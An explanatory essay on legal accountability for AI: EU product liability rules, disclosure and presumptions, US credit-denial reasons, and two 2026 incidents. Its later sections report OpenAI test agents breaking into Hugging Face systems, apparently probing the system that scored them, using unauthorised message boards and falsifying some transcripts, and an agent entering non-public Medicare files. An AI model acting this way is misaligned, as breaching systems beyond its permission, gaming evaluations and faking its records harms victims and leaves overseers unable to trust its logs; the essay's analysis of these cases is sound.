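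The organisation that has to explain a decision may not have the evidence to do so. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often record what goes into and comes out of an AI service, but not which version of the model they used, which documents it retrieved or which threshold they applied. If the supplier has since replaced the model, a bank can't even rerun an application. The AI Act's record-keeping duties should help, but the Omnibus deferred them.

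### Products that nobody can explain

An explanation of this kind would do little for the woman whose lung cancer a network missed. She needs compensation, and the individual right to an explanation covers the listed uses rather than medical devices. Her best claim may soon be under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law on defective products. Member states must implement it by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier ones.

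Under both directives a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, apart from free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Judges assessing a product must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale.

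The European Union (2024) states in a recital to its product liability directive that manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise later from machine learning within their control. This answers the elevator manufacturer in Matthias's example, who blamed changes that the machine had made after installation. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data, so the child knocked down by the galloping robot dog could claim. The executive who missed his meeting still couldn't, because the directive doesn't cover a lost business opportunity.

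Sony's one remaining defence would be to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. What its own engineers knew is irrelevant. This is close to Matthias's real gap, and countries may close it by abolishing the defence. Finland excludes it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), whereas Germany keeps it for nearly all products. Compensation for the same accident could therefore depend on the country.

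### One patient's claim, before and after

Suppose the woman with lung cancer sues the network's developer. What she has to prove depends on when the network reached the market:

| | Before 9 December 2026 | From 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the network a product? | Uncertain if it is separate software | Yes |
| Must she prove carelessness? | No | No |
| Who proves the defect? | She does, though national courts may draw inferences | She does, but the court presumes a defect if the developer withholds evidence it must disclose, if the network breaks a relevant safety rule, or if it obviously malfunctioned |
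| Who proves that the defect harmed her? | She does, with the same help | She does, but the court presumes the link if the harm is typical of that defect |
| What if the technology makes proof too difficult? | National courts decide how to deal with it | The court presumes the defect, the link or both if she shows that they are likely |
| Can she see the developer's records? | It depends on national procedure | Yes, as far as is necessary and proportionate, once she has shown that her claim is plausible |
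| Can the developer blame later changes? | Yes, if the defect probably arose after the sale | No, if the changes came from software within its control |

Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes two rulings under the old law in which the Court of Justice eased the burden of proof. Neither required anyone to explain how the product failed or caused harm. In 2015 the Court held that pacemakers could count as defective if they belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. In 2017 it allowed national courts to infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and had caused an illness, even without scientific consensus.

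The new presumptions make such reasoning easier, but the patient still has to show that the network was less safe than people could expect. A single miss doesn't show this, because the developer reported that its network misses one cancer in twenty. She can argue that the network's whole purpose is to prevent the harm she suffered, and the court must take that purpose into account. The developer will reply that no such test catches every tumour.

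The right to evidence may help her more. Suppose the court orders the developer to hand over its test results, and they show that the network missed 30 per cent of tumours next to scar tissue. The patient has scarred lungs, and nobody warned the hospital. A network that performed as advertised would still have missed 5 per cent of such tumours, so the share of these misses that the weakness explains is

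(30 − 5) / 30 ≈ 83 per cent

If the other patients are comparable to her, the weakness probably caused her miss, although nobody can say what the network computed when it read her scan. If the figure for scarred lungs had been 8 per cent instead of 30, the share would be (8 − 5) / 8, or 37.5 per cent, and she would probably need more evidence. The directive doesn't set a percentage for "likely", and countries may apply the word differently.

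The patient must also show that an earlier diagnosis would have spared her some harm, which is a question for cancer specialists. The developer can contest every presumption, but it can't reduce what it owes her because the radiologist also missed the tumour. It can ask the court to protect its trade secrets, but it can't withhold relevant evidence merely because that evidence contains them. According to Taylor Wessing's *Product liability directive*, nobody knows yet whether courts will presume a defect after a minor failure to disclose or only when important information is missing.

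Courts can order a developer to present evidence in an easily understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents from its records. Otherwise, the developer could comply fully with a disclosure order by handing over a table of weights that means nothing to the claimant. Clearer presentation makes test results and engineers' warnings easier to use, but it can't supply knowledge that the developer never had.

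### An uneven start and a missing companion

The patient's rights also depend on where she lives. Reed Smith reported that by late summer 2026 Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. A directive binds governments, so if her country misses the deadline, she generally can't rely on it directly against a private company.

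Germany, one of the twelve, published its new law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order third parties, including suppliers and the authorities that monitor product safety, to disclose evidence. This should help where the hospital, the developer and a cloud company each hold part of the evidence. But if a third party refuses, the court does not presume that the product was defective, and third parties may withhold their own trade secrets.

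At a German parliamentary hearing in April, a representative of the consumer associations asked for a right to information before a lawsuit, rather than only once a case is in court. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for one because he expected companies to produce evidence voluntarily to discourage hopeless claims (Deutscher Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). That is plausible where the evidence favours the company, but a patient with a good claim might have to sue before she could see the evidence supporting it.

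As a companion to the directive, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. According to a Council of the European Union document, the concern was that high initial costs and long proceedings might deter victims of AI from suing. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did so.

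The proposal's withdrawal matters most to people whose losses the product directive doesn't cover. A man wrongly rejected by a recruitment program has suffered no injury or property damage, so he has to rely on national liability law, data protection law and anti-discrimination law. The proposal would have helped the patient less. According to the think tank cep, it excluded cases where an AI system merely gave information to a person who then made the decision, and the developer could have argued that its network only advised a radiologist.

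### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation have required American lenders that refuse a credit application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, even if an applicant can't see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan.

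For a points-based score, the official commentary on the regulation describes an acceptable way to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Take the bank whose score was income − 2 × debt + 2 × years in current job, with money in thousands of dollars and a pass mark of 30. The applicant earned 40, owed 15 and had been in her job for five years. Suppose that people who just passed earned 50, owed 12 and had been in their jobs for two years on average:

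- Income: she has 40 points and they have 50, so she is 10 short.
- Debt: she has −30 points and they have −24, so she is 6 short.
- Years in job: she has 10 points and they have 4, so she is 6 ahead.

The bank should list income first and debt second. It does not have to tell the applicant how much each counted, so she learns less than she would from the formula, but she still learns which records to check.

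A neural network doesn't assign separate points to income and debt that a lender could compare to explain why it denied credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 that they must still give specific and accurate reasons when they use a complex algorithm. A lender can estimate the reasons with a method such as SHAP, but if it can't show that the estimates reflect how the model made its decisions, it risks sending out thousands of false notices. An interpretable model avoids this risk. This is one of the few areas where the law gives a company a direct financial reason to choose a model it can explain.

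Under an audit law such as Illinois's SB 315, auditors examine a company and its practices, so they can do much of their work without knowing why a model produced a particular output. Such a law can cover developers whose models nobody can explain, but it doesn't give a rejected loan applicant a reason that she could check or contest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 tested how well institutions can respond when AI agents do something their developer did not intend. In one, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the break-in later that month, investigated it, and published a report. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, released their own assessment on 26 August.

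The researchers worked from transcripts of the agents' actions and from the messages and files the agents exchanged. From these, they established that about 700 of more than 1,200 agents took part, and that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the system that scored their performance worked. This useful explanation of the agents' behaviour came from ordinary records rather than from weights.

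However, the records were not entirely reliable. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had done something else. METR described the falsification it found as small-scale. Investigators usually treat a machine's log as neutral evidence, but here the systems under investigation wrote some of the entries. A company that wants to rely on its logs in court will need copies that its agents can't alter.

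The assessment also did not determine when OpenAI learned that its agents were misbehaving, which is what matters most for blame. It mostly covered 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on 9 September. He alleged that OpenAI knew about the misbehaviour and let the tests continue, which he called reckless. If he can prove this, OpenAI's inability to predict the attack will be a poor excuse. Investigators could gather the evidence from alerts, e-mails and employees' memories without interpretability tools.

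Hawley sent 16 detailed questions and asked for documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He also complained that material had been redacted and that the outside researchers could not question the model behind most of the attack. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had investigated extensively and published what it had learned, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI now faced a forum that could question it, but the consequences reported that autumn were mostly bad publicity and political pressure.

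The new product directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if the attack had happened in Europe after December, because it compensates only natural persons and Hugging Face is a company. Hugging Face would have had to rely on a contract or on ordinary liability law, where it might again have had to show what OpenAI's staff knew and what they should have done.

### The Medicare portal

In Australia, the main failure was that the people affected did not hear about the incident. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and a government briefing later rated the impact as low.

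Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath of the breach from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages, which the government released in November at a senator's request. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it e-mailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff noticed the e-mail almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

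Services Australia checked its own logs against OpenAI's account, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security agency, helped with a forensic investigation. The prime minister's department led a taskforce to review the government's response, and officials considered whether to refer the matter to the police, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*. The investigators could work out who knew what, and when, to within minutes. They could see without explaining the agent's weights that OpenAI had waited about a month after documenting the breach, and that nine more days passed inside the government.

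OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had delayed telling anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it is better to report with partial information.

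Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's e-mail. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was using its own models to review about 50 petabytes of data for more. The victims therefore relied largely on the company responsible for the agents, and on models that might also make mistakes, to learn what had happened to them.

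The consequences included a public apology, a promise to notify victims immediately, and a ministerial request to move the portal's data to a safer platform. A criminal case would be difficult for the reason Bathaee gave. The basic federal offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI said it did not intend what the agent did, and nobody can prosecute the agent.

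Australian law is unusual in letting a court treat a company as having intended an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the conduct. Prosecutors could try to prove such a culture from the company's policies and its response to earlier warnings. But an employee, officer or agent of the company must still have committed the act. An agent here is someone who acts for the company in law, and a court would have to decide whether software could ever count as one.

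A duty to report incidents avoids questions of intent, because a company breaches it by failing to report, whatever anyone intended. The Australian government is considering such a duty and plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and OpenAI says it would welcome mandatory reporting. European data-protection law already gives companies 72 hours to tell the authorities about most breaches of personal data. With the same deadline for AI incidents, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. The deadline would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI found the breach, so the duty would also have to cover how soon a company checks what its agents have done.
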